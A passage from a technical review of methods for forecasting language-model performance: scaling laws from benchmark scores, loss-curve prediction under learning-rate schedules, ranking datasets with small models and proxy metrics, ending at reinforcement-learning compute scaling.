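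In July 2024, Ruan and colleagues revised the paper to stress that the predictions are based on benchmark scores, not compute. They also list as a limitation that the law doesn't directly apply to planning a pretraining run. A developer could in principle use it for that by estimating θ and ν from its own smaller models, predicting the large model's components, and putting those into the formula. This would add a second source of error, which the tests don't measure. Because the predictions start from benchmark scores, their lead isn't comparable with the leads of other methods. If Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount listed for Llama 3, it used over 400 times the compute of the largest fitted model, but the prediction for it relied on its own scores.

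### Models that had already begun to improve

The weak models in these fits used less training compute, but they don't always score at chance. Ruan and colleagues describe the fitted models as scoring only slightly above random. If scores have already started to rise, the law is extending a curve, which is easier than predicting the rise from models that score at chance.

For arithmetic, the objection is largely right, even with the lowered cutoff. Phi-1.5, a smaller predecessor of Phi-2, used only 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it belongs among the fitted models. The multiplication formula gives it a score of 35%, and gives 20% to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model also below the cutoff. Guessing would score close to 0% on this task, so those two scores would already show that the ability had emerged. A limit on compute can't exclude such models because families differ so much in efficiency.

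The objection is weaker for Persian-QA. On a scale where guessing counts as zero, the formula predicts a score of only 2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the fitted model with the most compute. For the Llama 2 recipe, it puts the 10% mark at 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 41 billion parameters at 2 trillion tokens, and the 50% mark at 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching the 10% mark would therefore take about six times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model.

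That estimate is also fairly stable. The laws with one to four components all put the 10% mark between 4.6 × 10²³ and 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For comparison, Wu and Lo marked the emergence point for this task by hand at 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

Results on unscrambling words give similar support. In an additional experiment, the researchers lowered the cutoff on this task to 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, where the new formula gives a Llama 2 model a score of 2.5%. The typical error on the stronger models, now including Llama 3.1 405B, was only 5 points. However, they chose each task's cutoff separately to show how low it could go, so this result is close to a best case.

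A less selective check gave the opposite result. Ruan and colleagues refitted the law with many compute cutoffs, holding out between 5% and 60% of the models, and added up the errors. On Persian-QA, the total error with three components was more than twice that with compute alone, so some of the earlier cutoffs must have produced very bad predictions. They also tried holding out models by their score on the task itself, which is closer to a real test of emergence. Three components then did much better than compute alone on arithmetic and moderately better on Persian-QA, but no better on unscrambling words.

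The choice of tasks reflects the same limit. When Ruan and colleagues extended the method to newer, harder benchmarks, they kept only those on which some open models already scored above a trivial level. This excluded IFEval (following precise instructions) and MUSR (reasoning about long stories). They also raised the compute cutoff to include more models with useful scores. The errors were 3 to 5 points on the three remaining benchmarks, which were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the hardest part of MATH, and BBH.

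The components can rank models that all fail a task, since even the weakest model has a HellaSwag score. But the formula also needs β and α, which set where on that ranking scores start to rise and how quickly, and flat scores can't determine either, just as they can't determine a loss threshold. A few models slightly above chance are enough to narrow down both values, and a pool of 77 models is more likely to include some than a single family is. So the method probably detects a rise earlier than most, but only once the rise has begun in at least one model.

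The ranking can also drift. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had gained on MMLU and GSM8K largely through training on similar tasks. Such a model looks more capable on the components than it is, so the law would overestimate its performance on a task that nobody had trained for. Leaked test questions would have the same effect, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for leaks.

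### Predicting models that don't exist yet

Like the observational law, *Sloth* (2024) assumes that a few underlying skills explain results on many benchmarks, and it fits public leaderboard data from many families at once. But it predicts those skills from a model's parameter count and training set size, so a forecaster can apply it to a hypothetical model that has no benchmark scores. Families share most of the structure, so the method can fit families with only one or two models. The paper reports accurate predictions for larger models and uses the estimated skills to predict results on more complex tasks, including coding and emotional intelligence.

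Forecasters can also predict how well the best models will perform by a certain date, rather than at a certain size. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of doing this on 38 public models. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict an intermediate measure, either the first principal component of several benchmarks or an Elo rating, which measures how often people prefer a model's answers to those of its rivals. For their own forecasts, the researchers chose to predict Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating.

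Pimpale and colleagues applied the method to three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), Cybench (computer security) and RE-Bench (machine learning research). They forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and that general-purpose agents built with little effort to get the most out of the model would solve 54%. They warned that both forecasts might be too low, because the method doesn't account for recent gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

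The 87% forecast is hard to score fairly because faults in the benchmark matter most at scores that high. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. This means at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. An agent that solved every problem correctly but was marked wrong on those 82 would score about 84%, three points below the forecast.

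The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. A result near 87% could reflect memorised solutions as much as skill, and a somewhat lower result could come from an agent that was as capable as predicted. The faulty tests affect the 54% forecast less, but whether it was right depends on what counts as little effort. Neither forecast predicts an emergence point, because agents could already solve some of these problems when Pimpale and colleagues made the forecasts.

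A date-based forecast also can't show what would happen if developers trained faster or slower than before. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) returns to compute as the predictor and estimates an upper boundary, the score that only a small share of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed after post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining). An ordinary fit runs through the middle of the scores, which mixes good recipes with bad ones. Sigmoids in log compute describe the upper boundaries well.

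For most tasks the boundary has been stable over time, so newer models haven't scored much higher than the best older ones at the same compute, but for mathematical reasoning it is still moving. A stable boundary indicates the least compute at which a good training recipe is likely to produce an ability. In mathematics, a boundary fitted to last year's models would overestimate that compute, and the ability could appear in a smaller model than forecast.

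## Predicting a training run's final loss from its early part

Once a large run has started, its own loss so far is better evidence about the outcome than the losses of smaller models. If an ability appears only below some loss, as the ability to answer MMLU questions did in the models trained by Du and colleagues, a forecast of the final loss helps predict whether the run will reach that level. Extending the loss curve along its current trend usually overestimates the final loss.

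The reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model's weights. Developers follow a schedule that raises it during a short warm-up and lowers it later. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the whole run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end, often over the last 10 to 20% of the steps. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the loss falls much faster as soon as the decay begins.

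In a common explanation, the loss is like a valley with a river at the bottom. Large updates move the model quickly downstream but also bounce it up the valley's sides, which raises the loss. When the updates shrink, the model settles towards the river, and the loss falls to reflect progress that the bouncing had hidden.

The size of the effect can be calculated from a formula that Tissue, Wang and Wang fitted to a 594-million-parameter model in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024). Suppose a run keeps the learning rate at 0.0002 for 50,000 steps, then lowers it linearly to zero over another 10,000.

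| Step | Learning rate | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Constant so far | 2.805 |
| 50,000 | Constant so far | 2.749 |
| 60,000 | Kept constant to the end | 2.737 |
| 60,000 | Lowered to zero over the last 10,000 steps | 2.669 |

Extending the curve from step 50,000 would give a predicted loss of 2.737, which is 0.07 nats too high. At a constant learning rate, the formula gives a loss of 2.669 only after about 360,000 steps.

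Comparing unfinished runs with finished ones leads to the same mistake. By this formula, a run of 25,000 steps that lowered the learning rate over its last 5,000 would end at a loss of 2.750, almost exactly that of the longer run at step 50,000. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues describes finished runs, so it doesn't apply to intermediate checkpoints.

### A law with an annealing term

Annealing means lowering the learning rate. Tissue and colleagues' law gives the loss at step s as

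L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. S₂ measures the annealing, and it builds up from a running quantity m:

mᵢ = λ × mᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ)

S₂ = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i. With λ at 0.999, the effect of a cut in the learning rate builds up over roughly 1,000 steps. Tissue and colleagues added this delay because the loss kept falling for a while after they switched from lowering the learning rate to raising it.

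For the 594-million-parameter model, L₀ is 2.628, A is 0.429, α is 0.55 and C is 0.411. At the end of the example run, S₁ is 11 and S₂ is 0.18, so the loss is 2.628 + 0.115 − 0.074 = 2.669.

To use the law, a forecaster needs the planned learning rate at every step and one or two complete loss curves from a model of the same size, trained with the same data, batch size and peak learning rate. The forecaster fits the law to these curves by minimising the error in the logarithm of the loss, measured with Huber loss to limit the influence of outliers.

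Tissue and colleagues fitted the law to two 20,000-step runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then predicted 60,000-step runs with other schedules, including one that repeatedly lowered and re-raised the learning rate. The average error was about 0.2%, or 0.005 nats. They report the same figure for a 293-million-parameter model over 120,000 steps and for a small mixture-of-experts model.

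Under the Llama 2 scaling law used earlier, an error of 0.005 nats in loss corresponds to an error of about 4% in compute, so the loss of a planned run is much easier to predict than the point at which an ability emerges.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Tissue and colleagues used 30,000-step curves to predict the loss of a 350,000-step run on 1.4 trillion tokens. The plotted prediction is close to the actual loss, but they give no error figure. They also fitted the law to the loss curve of BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters. Because that curve was already known, the fit shows only that the formula can describe such a curve.

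The compute required is a bigger obstacle when predicting a developer's largest run. The two 20,000-step runs together took two-thirds as many steps as each run they predicted, at the same model size. In the 1.7-billion-parameter test, the share was about a sixth. A developer can't use the first part of the main run instead, because S₂ stays at zero while the learning rate is constant, so the data contain no information about C.

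One way round this is to borrow the annealing effect from smaller models. Tissue and colleagues add a term for the parameter count N and let the benefit of annealing grow with it:

L = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) + B × N^(−β) − C × N^γ × S₂

They used this version to predict the whole curve of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from smaller ones, again with a close match on a plot.

### The multi-power law

The annealing law counts its delay in steps, so it predicts that the loss will keep falling for a while after the learning rate reaches zero, when the weights can no longer change. Tissue and colleagues acknowledge this, but a correction they tried made little difference to the fit. The problem shows more clearly in the schedule the law predicts to be best, which keeps the learning rate at its peak almost to the end and then drops it to zero within two steps. That schedule works badly in practice.

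The proof of that result comes from Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. Their own law treats every cut in the learning rate separately:

L(t) = L₀ + A × (S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − LD(t)

LD(t) = B × Σ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × G(ηₖ^(−γ) × Sₖ(t))

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−β)

S_W is the sum of the learning rates during warm-up, S₁(t) is the sum since then, and Sₖ(t) is the sum from step k to step t. Cutting the learning rate at step k eventually lowers the loss by B times the size of the cut. G is the fraction of that reduction that has happened by step t. It starts near zero and approaches 1 as training continues, but stops growing if the learning rate is zero.

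Luo and colleagues found the shape of G from runs with one sudden cut in the learning rate. In one of these runs, the extra reduction in loss grew slowly to about 0.09 nats and levelled off, and a power law fit this curve better than an exponential.

For the main test, Luo and colleagues fitted the law's seven constants to the loss curves of three runs per model size: a 24,000-step run with a constant learning rate, a 24,000-step run with a cosine schedule, and a 16,000-step run with one cut in the learning rate. They then predicted the loss for schedules of up to 72,000 steps, including two warmup-stable-decay schedules, and compared these predictions with the annealing law's.

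| Parameters | Mean error, annealing law (nats) | Mean error, multi-power law (nats) | Worst error, annealing law | Worst error, multi-power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 | 0.47% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 | 0.94% | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 | 1.00% | 0.70% |

Three runs that differed only in their random seed ended with losses about 0.001 nats apart, so there is only a little room for improvement.

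Correcting for learning-rate decay matters more than the exact form of the correction. With no correction, the mean error for the 25-million-parameter model was 0.038 nats. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the total drop in the learning rate reduced the error to 0.008 nats, and using the full law halved that.

Luo and colleagues also compared their multi-power law with the usual approach of fitting a power law to the final losses of several finished runs. Both methods were used to predict the final loss of a 128,000-step run of the 400-million-parameter model. The multi-power law came within 0.007 nats after being fitted to two 24,000-step loss curves. The usual approach was off by 0.024 nats, although its six runs took almost five times as much compute.

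Perhaps the best evidence for the law is a learning-rate schedule that Luo and colleagues designed by searching for the one with the lowest predicted loss. Such a search tends to find places where a formula is too optimistic, so a poor law would have produced a poor schedule. Instead, the schedule reached a loss more than 0.02 nats lower than the cosine schedule did. It also did better than cosine on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 144 billion tokens.

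Accuracy declined somewhat at higher peak learning rates and over long runs. One possible reason is that the same learning rate has less effect on large weights than on small ones. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs with different learning rates and weight sizes but the same effective learning rate, and argues that their losses follow the same path. *Puro-2B* (2026) refitted the multi-power law using the effective rate of one group of weights. If this works generally, a forecaster will have to know the schedule and also predict how the weights grow.

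### Decay branches and averaged checkpoints

A developer can also measure the effect of decay directly. The main run keeps a constant learning rate. From time to time, the developer copies a checkpoint, trains the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate to zero, and records the loss. The main run continues from the original checkpoint.

Each branch gives the final loss of a run that stops at that point. These losses are comparable because every branch is a finished run, so a power law fitted to three or more of them can be extended to the planned length. A single branch is also enough to provide the information about C that the annealing law needs and the main run lacks.

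Branches take fairly little compute. To get final losses at 100 evenly spaced run lengths, a developer could train one long run and add a branch covering the last 10% of each length. Tissue and colleagues calculate that this takes 12% of the steps that 100 separate cosine runs would take, or 22% with 20% branches. Fitting their law to one 50,000-step curve takes less than 1% of those steps, but it only estimates the losses that branches would measure.

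Prediction would take even less compute if learning-rate decay always lowered the loss by the same percentage. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports something close to this for models that generate text by repeatedly refining a corrupted sequence. Decay lowered their loss by a consistent 2.45%, so the paper concludes that researchers can fit scaling laws to runs without decay and then reduce the predicted loss by that percentage.

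That looks unsafe for ordinary language models, because Tissue and colleagues found that the drop grew with model size and training length. In the example at the start of this section, their formula gives a drop relative to a constant learning rate of 2.0% for the 25,000-step run and 2.5% for the 60,000-step run.

Averaging checkpoints imitates the learning-rate decay without further training. The developer averages the weights of several recent checkpoints from the stretch with a constant learning rate, then measures the loss of the result. In a simple noise model from *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the loss is roughly a smooth part plus a noise part proportional to the current learning rate. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley, the noise part is also proportional to the variance of the weights,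 so averaging K checkpoints with independent noise divides the noise part by K. If the noise adds 0.08 nats, averaging eight checkpoints would leave 0.01.

Real checkpoints saved close together share much of their noise, and those saved far apart include some with noticeably less training. Either problem makes the loss estimate too high, so it makes sense to check the average against at least one real decay branch.

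Schedule-free training builds averaging into the optimiser and removes the need for a decay phase, which makes the early part of the loss curve more useful for predicting the rest. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) finds that, after an initial burn-in, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. It reports that a curve of this form, fitted to the losses between 5% and 15% of a run, predicts the rest very accurately. But the developer has to train this way from the start, and Luo and colleagues cite a comparison in which an earlier schedule-free method did worse than warmup-stable-decay.

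### Curves that coincide after rescaling

Smaller models can also supply the shape of a large model's loss curve. Qiu and colleagues rescale each curve so that training time and the reducible loss (the part above L₀) both equal 1 at the end of the run:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

Here x is the fraction of training completed. When models of different sizes were well tuned and each trained for the compute-optimal number of tokens, their rescaled curves were almost identical. Qiu and colleagues call this scaling collapse.

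For a constant learning rate, the result follows from the usual scaling law. For p parameters and t tokens, that is

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

with units chosen to absorb the multipliers. Compute-optimal training keeps the final token term at r = ν/μ times the parameter term. At fraction x of the run, the token term is larger by a factor of x^(−μ), so

ℓ(x) = (r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The parameter count cancels out. Lowering the learning rate bends the curve, but the noise model implies that it does so in about the same way for models of all sizes.

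To forecast the final loss, one solves the formula for it. In a hypothetical run where μ and ν are both 0.3, ℓ is 1.26 a quarter of the way through training. If the loss at that point is 2.60 and L₀ is 1.80, the final loss should be 1.80 + 0.80/1.26, or about 2.44. If the learning rate decays, the forecaster would instead take ℓ(x) from the small models' measured curves.

Qiu and colleagues tested the collapse on transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained on image data and chess games. With a decaying learning rate, the rescaled curves differed less between model sizes than the reducible loss of a single size varied between random seeds. This held for up to the last half of training.

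The match between the curves is less useful for forecasting than it sounds, because each curve is divided by its own final loss, which cancels much of the chance variation in that run. A forecaster doesn't have the final loss yet, so that variation stays in the forecast. The paper shows that the curves coincide, but it doesn't predict the end of a held-out large run.

Researchers at the chip company Cerebras carried the idea over to ordinary language models. As Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, explain, curves coincide when three things match across sizes: the shape of the schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the optimiser's timescale,

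τ = B / (η × w × D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, w the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and D the total number of tokens. τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates. At 20 tokens per parameter and similar τ, the curves roughly coincided from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, about a thousandfold range of compute.

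The Llama 2 curves don't coincide because Meta trained every size on 2 trillion tokens, which is about 286 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 29 for the largest, and because τ varied too. A developer who wants to use small runs as a reference has to keep tokens per parameter and τ the same across the whole family, as Bergsma and colleagues did for Celerity, whose models have 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

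During the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity run, a numerical fault made the rescaled curve drift from the reference well before the raw loss began to rise. Bergsma and colleagues also fit a simple formula to the rescaled curves of small runs and use it to stop unpromising settings early when tuning larger models. Choosing between settings is easier than forecasting their exact final losses. They rescale each curve by dividing it by the whole final loss, without subtracting L₀, so a 1% error in the reference curve becomes a 1% error in the forecast. At a loss of 2.5, that is 0.025 nats, five times the typical error of the annealing law.

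### Spikes, new data and poor tuning

All of these methods describe smooth runs, and neither law has a term for a loss spike, where the loss suddenly jumps during training. People currently judge by eye whether a run has recovered from a spike or should restart from an earlier checkpoint. A reference curve can help them judge, because if the loss returns to the curve, the old forecast probably still holds, and if it settles above the curve, the forecast is too low.

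A change of data midway through training is harder to handle because it is often deliberate. Bergsma and colleagues note that many developers add high-quality mathematics, code or instructions late in training, often while the learning rate is falling. Tissue and colleagues assume the same data throughout and leave changes to future work. They argue that when a developer resumes training on new text, the change in learning rate usually affects the loss more than the change in text does. But the effect of the new text could still easily exceed 0.005 nats.

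The benefit of annealing can depend on the data. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) fits the annealing term to models trained on text and image captions, and has to multiply it by a factor that depends on the mixture. When text was scarce, the loss on text was much higher at a constant learning rate, but annealing removed a substantial part of the difference. A constant C fitted on one mixture may therefore be wrong for another. The simplest remedy is to run a decay branch on the data planned for the final phase.

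Poor tuning can make early comparisons between runs misleading. Falcon's developers chose the learning rate by continuing whichever run looked best after warm-up. Bergsma and colleagues' analysis suggests this is risky because, at a constant learning rate, a short optimiser timescale makes the loss fall quickly at first but level off at a higher value. The run that looks best early can therefore end with a higher loss than another run.

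Poor tuning also prevents the rescaled loss curves from collapsing onto one another. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every network width instead of adjusting it, the curves separated even at small sizes where the final losses were nearly identical. A developer can see this in a few small runs and correct the settings before using the curves to forecast a large one.

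## Predicting final abilities from early checkpoints and proxy tasks

Even a perfect forecast of the final loss doesn't tell us what the finished model will be able to do. Early task scores are a poor guide too, because many are still at chance and the others fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this fluctuation in *Signal and Noise*. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 points.

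Random seeds add more noise. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained each of their largest models three times and found that, on most tasks, the standard deviation between runs could reach 2 points. At that level, if one dataset is truly 2 points better than another, comparing one run on each would favor the worse dataset about one time in four.

Much of the work on early and small models therefore tries to predict only which of several training recipes will do best. This requires predicting the order of the scores, not their exact values.

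### Ranking datasets with small models

DataDecide, the collection on which Truong and colleagues tested item response theory, has models of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, for each of 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did, and random guessing would give 50%.

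Ranking datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, as measured by the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the target models used about 44 times as much compute as the small ones. Partly trained models predicted the ranking as well as smaller finished models that had used the same compute. This is a little surprising, since an unfinished run hasn't yet benefited from a low learning rate, but that handicap is presumably similar for every dataset and so hardly affects the ranking.

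Ranking the datasets at one small model size can't show whether one will overtake another at a larger size. Scaling laws could in principle predict this, but none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better choices of dataset than the single-size ranking for the same compute.

Heineman and colleagues looked for the reason why some benchmarks rank datasets better than others. They compared two quantities:

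signal = (best score − worst score) / average score, across models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last checkpoints of one run

Neither quantity predicted decision accuracy well by itself, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79. A benchmark's scores can be steady and still be useless for comparing datasets if all the datasets score about the same.

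Averaging a model's last few checkpoints reduces the noise and takes almost no extra compute. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the small and the large models, decision accuracy on an average of 30 tasks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Changing the metric helped far more. The table shows how often 150-million-parameter models ranked the datasets correctly when compared by ordinary task score and when compared by loss on the reference answer.

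| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, task score | Decision accuracy, loss on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, small models' task scores predicted the better dataset for a larger model no better than chance. Using loss instead raised decision accuracy to 90% on MATH, but Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same metric for both model sizes. The 90% therefore means that small models can predict which dataset will give a larger model the lower loss on written solutions. It doesn't measure how well they predict which dataset will lead to more correct answers, which is what a developer wants to know.

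Magnusson and colleagues tested that, scoring the small models by the probability of the right answer and the large ones by accuracy. On HumanEval and MBPP, decision accuracy rose from a trivial level to about 80%. On mathematics it stayed near chance, and it passed 80% only when they scored the large models by probability too. One plausible reason is that 1-billion-parameter models solve so few of these problems that their ranking is mostly noise.

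### Proxy tasks for tool use

Another way to get an early signal is to measure a different task. A proxy task is an easier task on which weak models already differ, and whose score tends to go with the score on the harder one. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, used proxy tasks to predict tool use, the ability to plan and make calls to outside software. Their target was the benchmark T-Eval. The procedure has four steps:

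1. Score the relevance of each candidate task. Zhang and colleagues took 17 public chat models and the base models behind them, and compared their results on 42 benchmarks with the chat models' results on T-Eval. Relevance, C, is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.
2. Score its robustness. They trained five small models on different kinds of text and three on reshuffled versions of the same text. Robustness, R, is the variance of the task's scores among the five divided by the variance among the three.
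3. Drop tasks with a low C or R and give each of the others a weight proportional to C × f(R), where f is an S-shaped function that limits the influence of extreme ratios.
4. Test each new model on the proxy tasks, add up its weighted scores, and rank the models by the total.

The correlations with T-Eval ranged from about −0.5 to 0.7. The most relevant tasks were mainly reasoning and programming tests such as HumanEval, GSM8K and MATH, which weak models also fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose six multiple-choice tests: a Chinese reading test (C3), a test of Chinese idioms (CHID), a Chinese exam benchmark (CMMLU), and three tests of whether one sentence follows from another (CMNLI, OCNLI and RTE).

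Four of these six are doubtful proxies, because models barely beat guessing on them. After 3.2 trillion tokens, one of the models scored 25% on CMMLU (four options), 33% on CMNLI (three), 37% on OCNLI (three) and 49% on RTE (two). Most of the predictive information must come from the other two, C3 and CHID.

The robustness figures are also unreliable. The paper gives ratios of 2.9 for CMNLI and 0.9 for OCNLI, but the ratios calculated from the small models' printed scores are about 67 and 31.

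In the 2024 test, Zhang and colleagues used proxies to rank five models and got one of the ten pairs in the wrong order, compared with four for perplexity (the exponential of the loss). This is less impressive than it sounds, because two of the models had trained on 3.6 trillion tokens and three on only 500 billion, so six of the pairs compared a long run with a short one. The proxies ordered three of the other four pairs correctly. The researchers also fine-tuned the same checkpoints they had measured, so the test didn't show whether the proxies could predict later performance from an earlier checkpoint.

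For a later study, *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters on 3.6 trillion tokens. At each size they used six recipes, combining three ways of filtering the data with two learning-rate schedules. They measured the proxies at four points, fine-tuned the finished models on examples of software calls, and tested them on T-Eval and on CIBench, which covers the use of a code interpreter. The six recipes make 15 pairs, and the table shows how many of these the proxies failed to rank correctly.

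| Tokens seen | 1.8 billion, T-Eval | 1.8 billion, CIBench | 7 billion, T-Eval | 7 billion, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The early rows understate the proxies' accuracy because three pairs in each row are ties. The two schedules hadn't yet diverged at 2.4 trillion tokens, so no measurement could have separated those pairs. Without the ties, the proxies correctly ranked all 12 remaining pairs for the larger model after 0.5 trillion tokens, a lead of about seven trillion tokens, and 10 of 12 for the smaller model.

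Still, those 12 pairs come from only three datasets. The early success on T-Eval amounts to ordering three datasets correctly at each of two sizes, which random guessing would do one time in 36. The three smaller models' combined proxy scores were also very close, at 45.0, 45.4 and 45.6. Checkpoints of a single run can differ by more than that on ARC Challenge.

The comparison with other methods uses the proxies' results at the end of pretraining, at 3.6 trillion tokens. At that point, ranking by perplexity put between 6 and 10 pairs in the wrong order, and ranking by an extrapolated scaling law put between 8 and 11 in the wrong order. Guessing would get 7.5 wrong on average. So the proxies can rank recipes by how well the models will use tools after fine-tuning, but they don't predict a model's tool-use score or the scale at which tool use emerges.

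### Measuring a model on an expert's solution

A model too weak to solve a problem may still assign a fairly high probability to each step of a correct solution, given the steps before it. Proxy metrics use this by measuring the probabilities the model assigns to a worked solution. The plain loss on the solution weights every token equally, although many tokens are ordinary phrasing whose probabilities give little evidence of whether the model could do the task.

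Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, propose rBridge, which measures a small model's loss on solutions written by a leading model and weights each token in proportion to the probability the leading model gave it. They report that, with proxy models of up to 1 billion parameters, rBridge ranked datasets using less than a hundredth of the compute needed by the best alternative they tried. They also report that a relation between rBridge and reasoning scores, fitted on one dataset, carried over to another for models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so the method can predict scores as well as rankings.

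*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* generalises the idea. For a solution of T tokens, each metric has the form

Φ = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

where mₜ measures how well the model did at token t and wₜ is the token's weight. For example, m could be 1 if the solution's token is among the model's five most likely and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tokens of a four-token solution come 1st, 3rd, 40th and 2nd in the model's ranking. With equal weights Φ is 3/4, and if the third token counts double it is 3/5. Ten such measures and eight ways of weighting give 80 metrics, all from one pass through the solution.

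In the first of the paper's three tests, the researchers ranked 18 models from different families on hard reasoning benchmarks, including the mathematics competition AIME. They trained a combination of the metrics on four benchmarks and applied it to two others. The combination's rank correlation with the true scores averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge, which Koh and colleagues built for choosing datasets. The best single metric reached 0.54, and no metric was best on every benchmark.

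The second test used the DataDecide models. One metric ranked more than 85% of the dataset pairs correctly using models with 4 million parameters and about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking by the small models' benchmark accuracy needed over a tenth of the target's compute to do as well. The researchers chose this metric because it did best of the 80 on the same collection, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a new set of datasets.

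In the third test, the researchers predicted accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They fitted a curve from the proxy metric to accuracy using checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B up to step 80,000, then compared its predictions with the model's accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. But the proxy was the best predictor on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exact.

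Such a curve converts a proxy value into an accuracy, so a real forecast also has to predict the proxy's final value. The researchers tested that step separately on the hard reasoning benchmarks, where small models and early checkpoints can be indistinguishable by accuracy. Over a fourfold increase in compute, the average error was 3% of the proxy's range. They didn't forecast accuracy on those benchmarks, so the method is untested as a way of predicting an emergence point.

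The weights can also be learned from data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen language model to give each token in 550 sample texts a weight for a particular benchmark. A sigmoid then converts a model's weighted loss into a predicted accuracy. They fitted the weights and sigmoid on smaller public models and tested them on larger ones, such as Llama 3 70B.

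| Benchmark | Typical error, weighted loss (points) | Typical error, plain loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 |

The gain is large on three of these four benchmarks. But the MMLU error was only 0.5 points on the models used for fitting, so the weights are partly specific to those models. In a second experiment, Ge and colleagues trained two series of their own on different data and added checkpoints from the first 50,000 steps of each to the fit. The typical error on the test series was 3.1 points on MMLU and 6.4 on GSM8K. The method predicts a score, but like the observational law, it starts from measurements of the target model itself, in this case its loss on each token.

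### Extending a reinforcement learning run

The methods so far forecast the results of pretraining, sometimes followed by light fine-tuning. Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A forecast for the pretrained model doesn't account for what the model gains from reinforcement learning.

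Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, forecast the later part of such a run from its earlier part. They fit an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R as a function of the compute C spent on reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

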